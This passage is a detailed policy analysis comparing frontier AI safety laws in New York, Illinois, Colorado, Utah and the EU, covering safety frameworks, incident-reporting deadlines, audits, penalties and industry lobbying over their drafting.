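The amendment, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repealed and replaced the June text. The June text was due to take effect 90 days after Hochul signed it, so it may technically have been in force for about a week in March. The new text takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The act no longer contains the deployment ban or the duty to have appropriate safeguards against an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Large developers must instead publish a safety framework, follow it and make no misleading statements about it. The state can no longer argue under the act that a model is too dangerous to release, only that its developer broke its own rules, said something false or failed to file something. Hochul had a point about specificity, since there is no agreed measure of unreasonable risk for AI models.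 But courts already decide what is unreasonable in negligence cases, and the ban would have let New York act against a developer with a weak framework. California has no such power under SB 53 either.

New York's law now uses California's definition of a reportable incident. California says the Hugging Face attack did not meet that definition, but New York's June definition would probably have covered an attack like it. By making its law more uniform with California's, New York copied a gap that California officials would soon try to close.

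The new text also imposes its full duties on fewer companies. Under the June text, a developer owed every duty once it had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100 million on computing for such models. The threshold is now $500 million in annual revenue, as in California. A start-up that has spent $150 million on training and has $50 million in annual revenue must still report incidents and publish a basic transparency report with each new model, but it does not need a framework and is not subject to the Attorney General's civil penalties. The new text no longer includes the clause on distilled models.

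The maximum penalty fell from $10 million to $1 million for a first violation, and from $30 million to $3 million for later ones. For a company with $600 million in annual revenue, the maximum for a first violation fell from about 1.7% of that revenue to about 0.17%. The amended section on violations also no longer lists court orders among the Attorney General's remedies.

Hochul's version is stricter than the June text in a few places. It lowers the threshold for a catastrophe from 100 deaths or serious injuries to more than 50. It also adds a requirement that large developers regularly send the state summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

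### What New York kept

New York kept the 72-hour deadline, a fifth of the time California allows. Reports go to a new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, instead of to the Attorney General. The office can write rules and consider additional reporting requirements, so New York can adjust part of its law without another bill.

The other main difference is registration. Large developers must file a disclosure statement to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in New York, and renew it at least every two years. Privately held developers must name everyone who owns 5% or more. The companies also share the cost of running the scheme. Unlike a licensing authority, the office has no power to refuse a developer because its model is dangerous. The fine for not filing is $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year, which is small for a company with revenue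 above $500 million, though other penalties can also apply.

### Who asked for the changes

Ha (2025), in *New York Governor Kathy Hochul signs RAISE Act to regulate AI safety*, reported that Hochul proposed scaling the bill back after the technology industry lobbied. That sequence is consistent with lobbying having ended the deployment ban, but the report names no company and no specific request, so it is not enough to attribute the change to OpenAI, Google, Meta or Anthropic.

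A second explanation is that Hochul wanted one standard for both states. SB 53 was not yet law when the Legislature voted in June, but it was by December, so she had a text to copy. She gave this reason herself in her press release, reproduced in EIN Presswire's *Setting a Standard for AI Transparency and Safety*, saying that the law built on California's and created "a unified benchmark". Lobbying for a weaker law and a wish for a uniform one would have produced much the same text. The short reporting deadline and the registration scheme are harder to explain as concessions to industry, since both go beyond what California requires.

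The sponsors presented the result as a victory. Assemblymember Alex Bores, whose congressional campaign an AI industry super PAC spent money to defeat, said in the same release that New York now had the strongest AI transparency law in the country and that it went beyond SB 53 in significant ways. He also said its supporters had defeated last-ditch attempts by "AI oligarchs" to wipe out the bill. Senator Andrew Gounardes called the result an enormous win. Neither mentioned losing the deployment ban, though a governor's press release would be an unlikely place to do so. The New York Law Journal (2025) was less enthusiastic, noting that the department's oversight would be narrower than the sponsors had hoped and calling the penalties modest.

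Bores's claim is right if one compares the final law with California's. He kept a faster deadline, a higher penalty for repeat violations, a regulator with rule-making power and the register. But the claim is misleading if one compares the final law with the bill he sponsored, because he lost the only provision that could have stopped a release.

Companies also influenced the law without lobbying, because New York, like California, made compulsory the safety frameworks that they had already adopted.

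### Registration and enforcement so far

New York opened its registration portal on 10 November 2026, and large developers have until 1 January 2027 to register, according to Infobae's *Nueva York exigirá a OpenAI y Anthropic informar en 72 horas* (2026). The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the state has said it may act against companies that do not register, but that a spokesperson declined to explain how. The statute requires the office to publish a list of the developers that have filed, so outsiders will be able to see which ones have not.

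The Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity and Trust, or DIGIT, runs the scheme. It made its first full-time hire only in September: Marc Gilman, the deputy director for the RAISE Act (Spangler (2026), *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*). Other staff of the Department of Financial Services were already working on the law, and more hires were to follow, according to WRFA's *AI Developers Required To Register With NYS, Follow Strict Guidelines*. On 17 November, Attorney General Letitia James announced a dedicated unit to enforce the law (EconoTimes' *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act* (2026)).

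A small office will struggle to judge a frontier developer's technical claims by itself. New York has tried to address this with a research centre at Binghamton University, which will test advanced AI systems independently and help DIGIT review the companies' frameworks. Infobae reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital. The centre gives the state expertise that does not depend on auditors paid by the developers, though the RAISE Act does not require developers to give it access to unreleased models.

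Hochul was considering additions to the law before it took effect. In September she said the state was looking at kill switches, which would isolate or shut down an out-of-control model, according to Infobae's *Multas de hasta USD 3 millones y reportes en 72 horas* (2026).

### Illinois and the annual audit

The Illinois General Assembly passed SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, in May 2026. The House approved it by 110 votes to 0 and the Senate by 52 to 5, according to a summary by the software company Airia, and LegiScan's *IL SB0315* describes its sponsorship as broadly bipartisan. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July. The votes do not show what any developer asked for, or whether the companies welcomed the bill, gave up opposing it or won changes before it reached the floor. This record is therefore not enough to credit or blame any company for the audit duty.

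Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI* notes that the Illinois law borrows many of its core obligations from California and New York. Large developers must publish a framework and transparency reports, and tell the state about risks from internal use. The law protects whistleblowers, as California's does, and according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, it follows New York in requiring large developers to keep a current filing on their ownership and business.

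Illinois's law adds an audit requirement, under which developers must retain an independent third party to check their compliance every year (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The developer must keep the unredacted report for as long as the model is deployed plus five years, publish a redacted version, and send copies to the state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General, according to Hoodline's *Illinois puts big AI on the hot seat* (2026), published before the signing. New York's June text had used the same retention period for safety protocols.

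Hoodline reported that the audits would start in January 2027. Law firms that analysed the signed act, including Latham & Watkins and Davis Wright Tremaine in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), put the start in January 2028. That is still two years before the audits that California removed from SB 53 before passing it would have started. The duty to publish a framework also begins in January 2028. During 2027, none of the three state laws will require an outside check of any developer.

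Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes the law as part of a shift from transparency to verification. That seems right, though the developer still hires its own auditor and writes the framework that the auditor checks. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that Illinois also has no licensing system for AI auditors. California has a register of auditors but doesn't require developers to hire one. A developer could combine the stronger parts of both systems by using an auditor from the Californian register to meet the Illinois requirement, although neither state requires this.

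### The three laws compared

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act, as amended) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models above 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million in annual revenue | Same | Same thresholds |
| Safety framework | Large developers, since January 2026 | Large developers, from January 2027 | Large developers, from January 2028 |
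| Deadline for incident reports | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | Not required | Not required | Every year for large developers, from January 2028 |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for each later one | Up to $3 million for later violations |
| Start date | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, except for frameworks and audits |

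### An incident in March 2027

Suppose that a developer had $600 million in revenue in 2026 and has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, which people use in all three states. At 9 a.m. on Monday 1 March 2027, it discovers that it lost control of the model and that someone was injured as a result. This counts as a critical safety incident. If the model still poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has the following deadlines:

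- **Tuesday 2 March, 9 a.m.** It must warn an appropriate authority, such as the police or a public safety agency, under the 24-hour rules of California and New York. In New York this warning does not replace the later report to DIGIT.
- **Thursday 4 March, 9 a.m.** It must report to DIGIT in New York. Illinois has the same 72-hour limit, but there the report goes to both the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security and the Attorney General, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New law establishes AI safety and transparency standards* (2026).
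- **Tuesday 16 March.** It must report to the California Office of Emergency Services.

New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident may start before the company is sure one occurred. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* explains that the 72 hours begin when the developer either determines that an incident occurred or learns enough to reasonably believe that one did. If engineers had strong evidence on Saturday and management confirmed it on Monday, the report would be due on Tuesday.

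The report is short. New York requires the date of the event, the reasons it qualifies, a plain description and a note on whether it involved internal use of the model. The developer may correct the report later. The developer could therefore write one document by Thursday morning, adapt it to each state's form and send it to all four offices 12 days before California's deadline.

Some duties do not depend on the incident. The developer should have registered in New York by 1 January. If it assessed catastrophic risks from internal use between January and March, it must send DIGIT a summary by 30 April, because the department's guidance allows 30 days after each quarter ends. California expects similar summaries. If the developer materially changes its framework because of the incident, both states give it 30 days to publish the new version and its reasons.

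### Patchwork or convergence?

Lawyers disagree about whether the California, New York and Illinois laws form a patchwork or a common standard. Levi and colleagues write that Illinois has added to an "emerging patchwork" of state laws, and Mondaq calls New York's act "another unique state standard". Davis Wright Tremaine describes the three laws as "substantially harmonized" and a de facto national standard. The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* likewise expected that California and New York would have "largely converged" once the amendments passed.

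The details suggest that the state laws are converging. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* compares SB 53 with the amended act and finds that the two require identical frameworks and transparency reports and define catastrophic risk in the same way. The remaining differences concern deadlines, recipients, registration and audits. None of them requires a company to do in one state what another forbids, so a developer can comply everywhere by following the strictest rule on each point. In the example, complying with three laws meant sending one short report to several addresses, which is a nuisance but manageable for a company with $600 million in revenue.

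The patchwork argument is stronger on two other points. First, attorneys general and courts in different states can interpret the same words differently. DIGIT, for example, does not have to share California's view of the Hugging Face attack. A single late report could also lead to three separate penalties. Second, the strictest state effectively sets the rule for the whole country. A San Francisco developer will have to hire an auditor because Illinois legislators voted for it. People who want a single federal law can reasonably object to this even if the paperwork is light.

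Three states are also a small sample, and they did not write their laws independently. New York replaced its own approach with California's, and Illinois started from both. Because the similarity comes from copying, it will last only as long as each state keeps copying the others' changes. California's law has a clause on accepting a federal incident-reporting rule, and New York copied it, so both states have prepared for that kind of change.

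The states have not prepared for changes to each other's laws. Newsom's experts want incident reports within 48 hours and a broader definition of a loss of control, Hochul is considering kill switches, and DIGIT can add reporting requirements by regulation. If California adopted the 48-hour deadline and the other states kept theirs, the developer in the example could no longer send everyone the same report on Thursday, because it would be a day late in California.

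## Colorado and Utah: a law replaced and a bill stopped

Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in 2024 and repealed it two years later, before it took effect. In January 2026, a Republican legislator in Utah introduced a frontier AI bill that closely resembled California's SB 53. The White House opposed the bill, and the Utah House never held a final vote on it.

### Colorado's AI Act

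The Colorado AI Act dealt mainly with discrimination in decisions such as hiring and lending, not with catastrophic risk. It regulated "high-risk" AI systems to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning biased results that disadvantage certain groups, according to KUNC's *Justice Department joins Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026). Its history still matters for AI safety law because companies could make the same objections to a law on frontier models: that it costs too much, sets vague standards and violates the Constitution.

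Governor Jared Polis signed the act in May 2024 despite concerns about it, and called for revisions before it took effect, National Law Review reported. Companies therefore had to prepare for duties that they had good reason to expect would change. Hochul agreed on changes to New York's RAISE Act before she signed it, but Colorado's revisions took two years. Meanwhile, legislators postponed the Colorado act's start date from February to 30 June 2026, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

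On 9 April 2026, xAI sued Colorado's attorney general, Philip Weiser, to stop the act from taking effect. Musk had supported SB 1047, but that bill was about catastrophes. xAI's central argument, according to JURIST's *Colorado sued by xAI over supposed constitutional violations in new AI bill*, was that developing an AI model is an "expressive act" protected by the First Amendment. The company said Colorado was forcing it to alter its training data and its model's standing instructions to fit the state's opinions. Jenner & Block's *DOJ Joins xAI in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado AI Act* reports that xAI also argued that key provisions were too vague and that the act burdened interstate commerce.

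If courts accepted the free-speech argument, it could also threaten safety laws that tell developers how to build their models. Disclosure laws look somewhat safer so far. According to Jenner & Block, xAI had also sued over a California law on disclosing training data, and a district court refused to block that law while the case continued. xAI's appeal was still pending, so the ruling is only an early sign.

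The US Justice Department moved to join the Colorado case on 24 April, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). The department argued that the act violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection by requiring companies to prevent unintentional "disparate impact" (worse results for a group defined by race or sex) and by exempting some forms of discrimination meant to advance diversity.

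Three days later, a federal court issued a temporary order blocking enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Such an order preserves the status quo during a case without deciding whether the law is constitutional. Colorado's legislators replaced the act before any court had ruled on that question. Polis signed the replacement, SB 189, on 14 May, about six weeks before the old act was due to take effect.

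### What the replacement removed and kept

SB 189 regulates automated tools that "materially influence" important decisions about people, such as those on jobs or education. The table draws on Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026), DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026), Holland & Knight (2026) and a version of that firm's analysis on Mondaq.

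| | The 2024 act | SB 189 |
|---|---|---|
| Preventing algorithmic discrimination | An affirmative duty | Removed |
| Risk management programmes | Mandatory | Removed |
| Impact assessments | Every year | Removed |
| Transparency | Disclosures about high-risk systems | Kept in a new form, with documentation duties and rights for consumers |
| Special rules for insurers, creditors, health care and education | Few or none | Added |
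| Contracts that make another party pay for a company's own discriminatory use of a tool | No rule | Void |
| Start date | February 2026, then 30 June 2026 | 1 January 2027, unless xAI's suit delays it |

The argument for replacing the old act is that it was costly to follow and unclear. It burdened employers and other users of AI as well as developers. The law firm Proskauer listed risk management programmes, impact assessments, annual reviews and disclosures among the requirements that worried them. The act also required "reasonable care" against discrimination, and a company that buys a hiring tool may not know how much testing counts as reasonable. SB 189 removes that uncertainty, but it covers tools that play a meaningful role in a decision, and employers and courts could disagree about which tools do.

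The case against the rewrite is that companies no longer have to look for discrimination before it harms people. Suppose a hiring tool rejects 60% of older applicants and 40% of equally qualified younger ones. An applicant who receives a notice learns that the tool influenced the decision, but can't see the pattern without everyone's results. The old act's annual impact assessment was the provision most likely to reveal it. The rewrite also went further than the Justice Department's argument seems to require. It dropped both the duty to measure results and the duty to equalise them, although a state can impose the first without the second.

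### Why Colorado gave up the act

Efforts to change the act began before the lawsuit. Polis asked for revisions in 2024, and legislators had been working on them since, according to CBS News' *Colorado governor signs new AI regulation bill to replace 2024 law*. Legislators must also have postponed the act before its original start in February 2026, and xAI did not sue until April. Concern about how legislators drafted the act is therefore the best-supported reason for replacing it. A change of governor cannot explain the replacement, since Polis signed both laws.

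Litigation and federal pressure probably affected the timing. President Trump's December 2025 executive order against state AI laws named only Colorado's. The suit and the Justice Department's intervention then came in the last five weeks of a legislative session that ended on 13 May. Without a new law, the state would have had to defend the old one in court. Weiser said he would not enforce the old act over the summer, but Lowenstein Sandler describes this as a decision made while the new law had yet to take effect.

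xAI asked for the act to be blocked before the legislature repealed it, and the duty it attacked is gone. But it made its request to a judge, while legislators were already rewriting the law for other reasons, so there is not enough evidence to credit xAI with the content of SB 189. The evidence on lobbying is weaker still. Lowenstein Sandler mentions "significant industry criticism", which establishes that companies were unhappy but not which company asked for which change.

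### Utah's HB 286

Doug Fiefia's HB 286, the Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), used California's thresholds of 10^26 operations and $500 million in annual revenue. Large developers would have had to:

- publish and follow a public safety plan for catastrophic risks, covering the same kinds of topics as a Californian safety framework
- publish and follow a child protection plan if they ran a chatbot that minors were likely to use and that had at least a million monthly users
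- report safety incidents to Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy within 15 days, with a 24-hour rule for imminent danger like California's
- pay up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

The bill's right to sue was narrow. Employees could have sued a developer that punished them for reporting a safety concern, and could have won reinstatement and double back pay. Parents whose child was harmed would have gained no new claim, but would have kept their existing ones.

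Utah's HB 286 would have closed two of the gaps in California's rules on incidents. It would have counted theft of model weights as an incident even if nobody was hurt, and also a loss of control that showed a "materially increased catastrophic risk". The Hugging Face attack might have met the second test if Utah officials had judged that it showed such an increase in risk. But only large developers would have had to report incidents, which made the bill weaker than California's rules in that respect.

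Before a House committee heard the bill on 27 January, Fiefia had made concessions by removing a mandatory outside audit and the creation of safety protocol standards, Cabrera (2026) reported in *Utah bill requires AI companies to share safety plans for children*. Cabrera does not say who had asked for these changes. The committee recommended the bill by 8 votes to 0, according to the Utah House of Representatives (2026).

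TechNet, a network of technology executives, testified that the bill went well beyond California's and New York's laws and mixed two separate subjects, child safety and frontier models. Its objection was stronger against the chatbot rules than against the rest of the bill. TechNet was right that the child protection plan was new, and the start date of 6 May 2026 would have left companies little time to prepare. But the rules on catastrophic risk mostly followed California's, with the same 15-day deadline, and the maximum penalties matched those New York was adopting.

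Fiefia told the committee that the bill "doesn't touch development". That was an overstatement, because the bill would also have required developers to describe how they managed the risks of models they used only internally. But they could have chosen their own precautions, so the bill would not have dictated how to build a model.

### The White House letter

Some accounts of the bill's defeat get the order of events wrong. The legislative dates below come from the action logs of FastDemocracy's *Artificial Intelligence Transparency Amendments* (2026), Better Utah and BillTrack50 (2026).

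- **About 1 February.** White House officials began urging Fiefia not to move the bill forward. A source told Axios in mid-February that these conversations had taken place over the previous two weeks (Axios' *Scoop* (2026)).
- **5 February.** The bill came up on the House floor, and the House "circled" it, which means setting a bill aside without a vote.
- **12 February.** The White House sent a one-sentence memo to the majority leader of the Utah Senate, Kirk Cullimore.
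- **3 March.** The House returned the bill to its Rules Committee.
- **6 March.** The House filed it among the bills that had not passed.

The White House memo *Opposition to Utah HB 286* (2026) said the administration was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". The memo gave no legal argument and proposed no amendment. According to Axios' source, a White House official said Fiefia could do nothing to satisfy him.

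Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) says that the bill died in the Senate, but according to the logs it never left the House. The mistake may have arisen because the memo went to a senator, or because a different AI bill did fail in the Senate. Utah Public Radio's *Utah AI regulation bill stalled after opposition from the White House* (2026) says that the House majority leader, Casey Snider, moved to circle the bill a few days after the memo, but according to the log the motion came a week before the memo.

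So the memo cannot have caused the first delay, though the earlier conversations might have. It better explains why the House never took the bill up again. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, a Utah group that supported the bill, said the memo had created enough confusion to doom it, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). She had an interest in blaming the White House, but the Republican speaker of the House, Mike Schultz, gave a compatible account. *As White House blocks Utah AI bill* (Cabrera, 2026) reported that he told reporters he could understand the administration's concerns about a state making rules that touched on national security.

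It is hard to tell what the national security problem was. KUER's *Trump is pressuring Utah on an AI bill* (2026) reported that the bill's Senate sponsor, Michael McKell, also mentioned national security concerns but did not explain them when asked. The bill let developers remove information from published documents to protect national security, and it excluded lawful activity by the federal government from its definition of catastrophic risk. If those clauses were too weak, the White House could have asked for stronger ones.

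HB 286 might have failed even without the memo. Cullimore already had doubts in January, before the memo was sent. He wanted a "super light touch" on AI development and thought the bill might conflict with the intent of Trump's executive order, although he did not call it dead on arrival (KSL's *Deadly AI relationships with children?*). Fiefia's other AI bill, on companion chatbots, had Schultz's backing and passed the House by 68 votes to 1, but it fell three votes short in the Senate, according to KSL's *Utah built a shield against AI harm*. HB 286 was more controversial and would also have had to pass the Senate.

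Even so, federal pressure is the best-supported cause of the bill's defeat. Litigation played no direct part, since there was no law to challenge. The White House did not propose changes to the text that would have made the bill acceptable. TechNet testified against the bill, but the committee then voted for it unanimously. The press accounts contain no report of a frontier developer asking Utah or the White House to stop the bill, so they give no basis for crediting or blaming OpenAI, Anthropic, Google or Meta.

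*Trump wants to stop states from regulating AI* (Riccardi, 2026) reported that, as in Utah, AI bills in Republican-led Louisiana and Missouri stalled because of resistance from the Trump administration. In early March, 50 Republican state lawmakers wrote to Trump that they were "deeply concerned" about officials pressing legislators to abandon such bills. The dispute was therefore partly among Republicans, and the number of seats each party held would not have predicted it.

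### Fiefia's account and his election

Fiefia had worked in sales at Google, where he eventually managed a team that helped companies use an early AI model. He told Riccardi that the experience convinced him that large technology companies cared about profit and not about "doing right for the human race".

He became more critical of the White House publicly over the spring. In February he described the memo as the start of a "future partnership and dialogue". By April he summed up the administration's position as "We want zero regulations on AI" and told Republican activists that it was wrong. He argued that defending states' rights mattered most when his own party held the presidency.

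Daniel McCay, the state senator he was challenging in the Republican primary, was glad that the bill had died. McCay said that it went beyond child safety to cover whistleblowers and the disclosure of risks, and that it would have driven Utah "out of the AI innovation business". He was right about the bill's scope, but his prediction is less convincing because developers that serve the whole country already had to meet most of the same duties in California, wherever they were based.

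Fiefia beat McCay on 23 June by 69.5% to 30.5%. The result shows that a Republican could defy the White House on AI and still win easily in that district, though voters may have had other reasons to prefer him. He told Axios that the Senate would give him "a larger opportunity" to work on the same issues (*AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*, 2026). He was promising to continue with AI policy, but not necessarily to reintroduce HB 286. In late November, Broadband Breakfast still treated it as an open question whether he would bring a frontier bill to the Senate in 2027.

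A new bill might get more help from Utah's Republican governor, Spencer Cox, who said in February that regulation should be left to the states. In September he asked Congress to set minimum federal standards that would require reports of serious safety incidents and protect employees who raise concerns, according to FOX 13's *Gov. Cox calls on AI framework*. HB 286 had contained both measures. Cox also called for independent evaluation of AI systems throughout their development, which is close to the audit requirement that Fiefia had removed to make his bill easier to pass.

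## The European Union: the AI Act's rules for general-purpose models and the code that companies helped write

The EU's AI Act, which applies in all 27 member countries, describes only in general terms how developers of frontier models must deal with severe risks. The details are in a Code of Practice, a voluntary document that independent experts wrote in 2024 and 2025 while companies, researchers and campaign groups commented on the drafts. Companies therefore had two chances to shape the rules, first during the negotiations over the Act in 2023 and then during the drafting of the Code.

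### How general-purpose models entered the Act

The European Commission's 2021 proposal for the Act regulated AI by its uses. It banned some uses, set stricter rules for risky ones and left most others alone, as Corporate Europe Observatory's *Byte by byte* (2023) recounts. That approach works badly for general-purpose models, because the same model can draft a letter, rank job applicants or help with a cyberattack. The problem became urgent after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and legislators hastily added rules for such models, according to Verfassungsblog's *When Guidance Becomes Overreach* (2025).

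The European Parliament wanted binding duties for developers. OpenAI had told EU officials in 2022 that a model like GPT-3 was not high-risk in itself, though some uses of it might be. Mistral, a French start-up founded in 2023, wanted the law to regulate products built on models, not the models themselves. In November 2023 the French, German and Italian governments proposed that developers follow codes of conduct, at first without penalties for breaking them.

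Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, blamed the technology companies for this resistance. *Byte by byte* used internal documents and lobbying data to argue that they had disproportionate access to officials during 2023 and had largely prevented requirements for the most capable models. The claim about requirements was premature, because the group published it in November, before the negotiations ended. In December, after a 36-hour session, Parliament, the Commission and the member states agreed on a text with binding duties. The group's later report, *Coded for Privileged Access*, made the more defensible claim that most of those duties had been "severely watered down".

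The three governments got part of what they wanted. The Act leaves much of the detail to a voluntary code, but the duties behind the code are binding and carry fines. OpenAI's position also partly prevailed, because the Act puts general-purpose models in a separate chapter and does not class them as high-risk. But several companies and governments wanted lighter rules for models, so the final text does not show whose arguments mattered. France, for example, may have wanted to protect Mistral whether or not the company asked it to.

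### Two tiers of duty

The Act requires every provider of a general-purpose model to document the model, share certain information with authorities and with companies that build on the model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

Providers of models with systemic risk must also assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The Commission's list of these harms includes chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear incidents, loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and threats to fundamental rights. A company that trains a model with 5 × 10^24 operations must document the model and summarise the training data, but it normally has no duty to test whether the model could help someone build a weapon. If its next model takes 2 × 10^25 operations,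 that model passes the Act's threshold and the company must also do this testing. Unlike California, New York and Illinois, the EU applies its stricter duties regardless of a company's revenue, so they also cover a start-up whose model passes the threshold.

According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), these duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine providers for breaking them until a year later. The companies spent much of the time before both dates arguing about what the duties meant in practice.

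### How the experts drafted the Code

The Code gives providers a practical way to comply with the Act. A company that does not sign it has the same legal duties but must show in some other way that it meets them. The drafting took about ten months:

1. **September 2024.** The Commission appointed 13 independent experts to draft the Code. They led four working groups with nearly 1,000 participants from industry, civil society and universities, according to Nemitz and Oueslati (2025), in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*.
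2. **Late 2024.** The experts published a first draft, collected comments and issued a second draft in December.
3. **March 2025.** The third draft contained two commitments for all providers and 16 more for providers of models with systemic risk, according to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Participants sent their last comments at the end of the month, and the chairs then worked on the final text in private.
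4. **May 2025.** The Code missed its deadline of 2 May. The AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose models, said that all stakeholders had asked for more time to give feedback, according to STM's *Lobbying intensifies on EU Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI*.
5. **July and August 2025.** The Commission published the final Code on 10 July, and by 1 August it had confirmed it as an official way to comply with the Act.

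### Who had access to the drafters

Model providers had their own workshops with the chairs of the working groups. Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, a German campaign group, investigated the process through interviews with insiders and confidential lobbying papers. They found that 15 of the companies invited to these workshops, nearly half, were from the US, including Google, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic. Mistral was also invited.

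The other 350 or so organisations could not attend. The AI Office had promised to share the minutes, but insiders said it never did. For the large meetings, participants submitted questions in advance on an online platform and voted on them, and the AI Office normally considered the ten most popular. Participants could not unmute themselves or post comments during the meetings. Civil society groups did not get their own workshop until after the third draft, when officials told them that only minor changes were still possible.

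The Commission described the process much more favourably. "Co-designed by AI stakeholders, the Code is aligned with their needs," said Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology, in a statement quoted by IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Google had complained in January 2025 that other participants heavily outweighed model developers. Those participants did outnumber the developers, but their numbers gave them little influence if most of them couldn't speak.

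There is a reasonable case for separate workshops, because developers know which tests are feasible and may not want to discuss their security in front of competitors and hundreds of other people. Jimmy Farrell of the think tank Pour Demain told the investigators that the workshops could be seen as a compromise, because the Act did not require the Commission to include civil society at all. But these reasons do not explain why the AI Office withheld the minutes, which it could have edited to protect confidential information. Nemitz and Oueslati wrote in late June that the Commission was still giving a few leading US companies privileged access as drafting neared its end.

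The same campaign groups also complained about the consultants who supported the AI Office. *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code* (Kroet, 2025) reported that the groups were taking the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. One of the consultancies, Wavestone, had helped Microsoft introduce its AI assistant in French companies and had won a Microsoft partner award. This complaint is weaker than the one about access, because insiders said the consultants organised meetings and reviewed or summarised comments. That work gave them some influence over what the experts read, but it did not amount to writing the Code. Christoph Demmke, a professor of public management, told the investigators that such ties do not automatically amount to a conflict of interest, though they could be a problem for democratic legitimacy.

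### What changed between the drafts

The companies' access matters most if it changed the code's text. The table compares provisions in the second and third drafts, as Corporate Europe Observatory describes them. The copyright provisions fall outside AI safety law, but the changes to them show how much the experts changed their position.

| Provision | Second draft | Third draft | Who asked |
|---|---|---|---|
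| Large-scale, illegal discrimination | A systemic risk that providers must assess | One of the "other types of risk for potential consideration" | Google and Microsoft, in identical wording |
| Datasets obtained from others | Copyright due diligence | Reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information | Google and Microsoft objected to the stricter duty |
| Use of a model to infringe copyright | Prohibited | Reasonable efforts to reduce the risk of infringing output | Technology companies in general |

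The change on discrimination is the best-documented case of company influence on the Code. Google and Microsoft asked for it in papers they sent to member states, and the next draft contained it. The companies therefore deserve some credit or blame for the change, though it is unclear how much of the papers the Code's chairs saw. The papers' identical wording suggests that the two companies coordinated or copied from the same source.

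According to the law firm Gilbert + Tobin, the drafters argued that developers can't know every use of a general-purpose model, so the companies that build products on it should be responsible for human rights violations. They also read the Act as covering only risks that arise from a model's most advanced capabilities. That interpretation has some force, since a company does not need a frontier model to discriminate against job applicants. But the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, pointed out in *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025) that the Act's introductory text gives harmful bias and discrimination as examples of the risks it addresses.

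The third draft required a provider to check for discrimination only if it judged the risk to be reasonably foreseeable and specific to the model's high-impact capabilities. 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) warned that companies building on a model might then learn nothing about risks that its provider had chosen not to examine. The letter also objected that the commitment on outside assessors covered only risks that the provider had identified. A provider could therefore avoid outside assessment of a risk by leaving it off its list.

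The final Code partly met these objections. Its mandatory list of risks still leaves out fundamental rights, but providers must also identify other systemic risks that their model could create, considering factors the Code sets out. Google and Microsoft therefore kept most of what they had gained. The omission did little to weaken protection against catastrophes, because risks such as weapons of mass destruction and loss of control stayed on the mandatory list. It also brought the EU's rules closer to the narrower definition of catastrophic risk that California adopted a few months later.

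The final Code kept a requirement for outside evaluators to test models with systemic risk, with exceptions, for example if a developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and failed to find one. This goes further than the Illinois audit in one respect, because the evaluators test what the model itself can do. One person from a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that the industry had resisted outside evaluation, but far less than it resisted the copyright rules. No company is named, so the wording can't be attributed to any particular one.

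The third draft also contained no key performance indicators, which are measurable targets for compliance, and put more weight on reporting. Companies had complained about excessive detail. *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, called the rules in the second draft overly prescriptive and possibly dangerous. Outside industry, Verfassungsblog also argued that the draft went beyond the Act. Having fewer fixed targets gives developers room to improve their methods, but makes it harder for an official to say that a company has fallen short.

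Politics may explain some of the softening. At a summit in Paris in February 2025, US Vice President JD Vance warned that European regulation could kill AI, and Virkkunen promised that the Code would not create "any extra burden". The third draft followed a month later. Euronews (2025) reported on 30 April that the US government had also written to the Commission to object to the Code. Because that letter became public after the third draft, it more plausibly influenced the final version than the changes in the table.

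### Who signed

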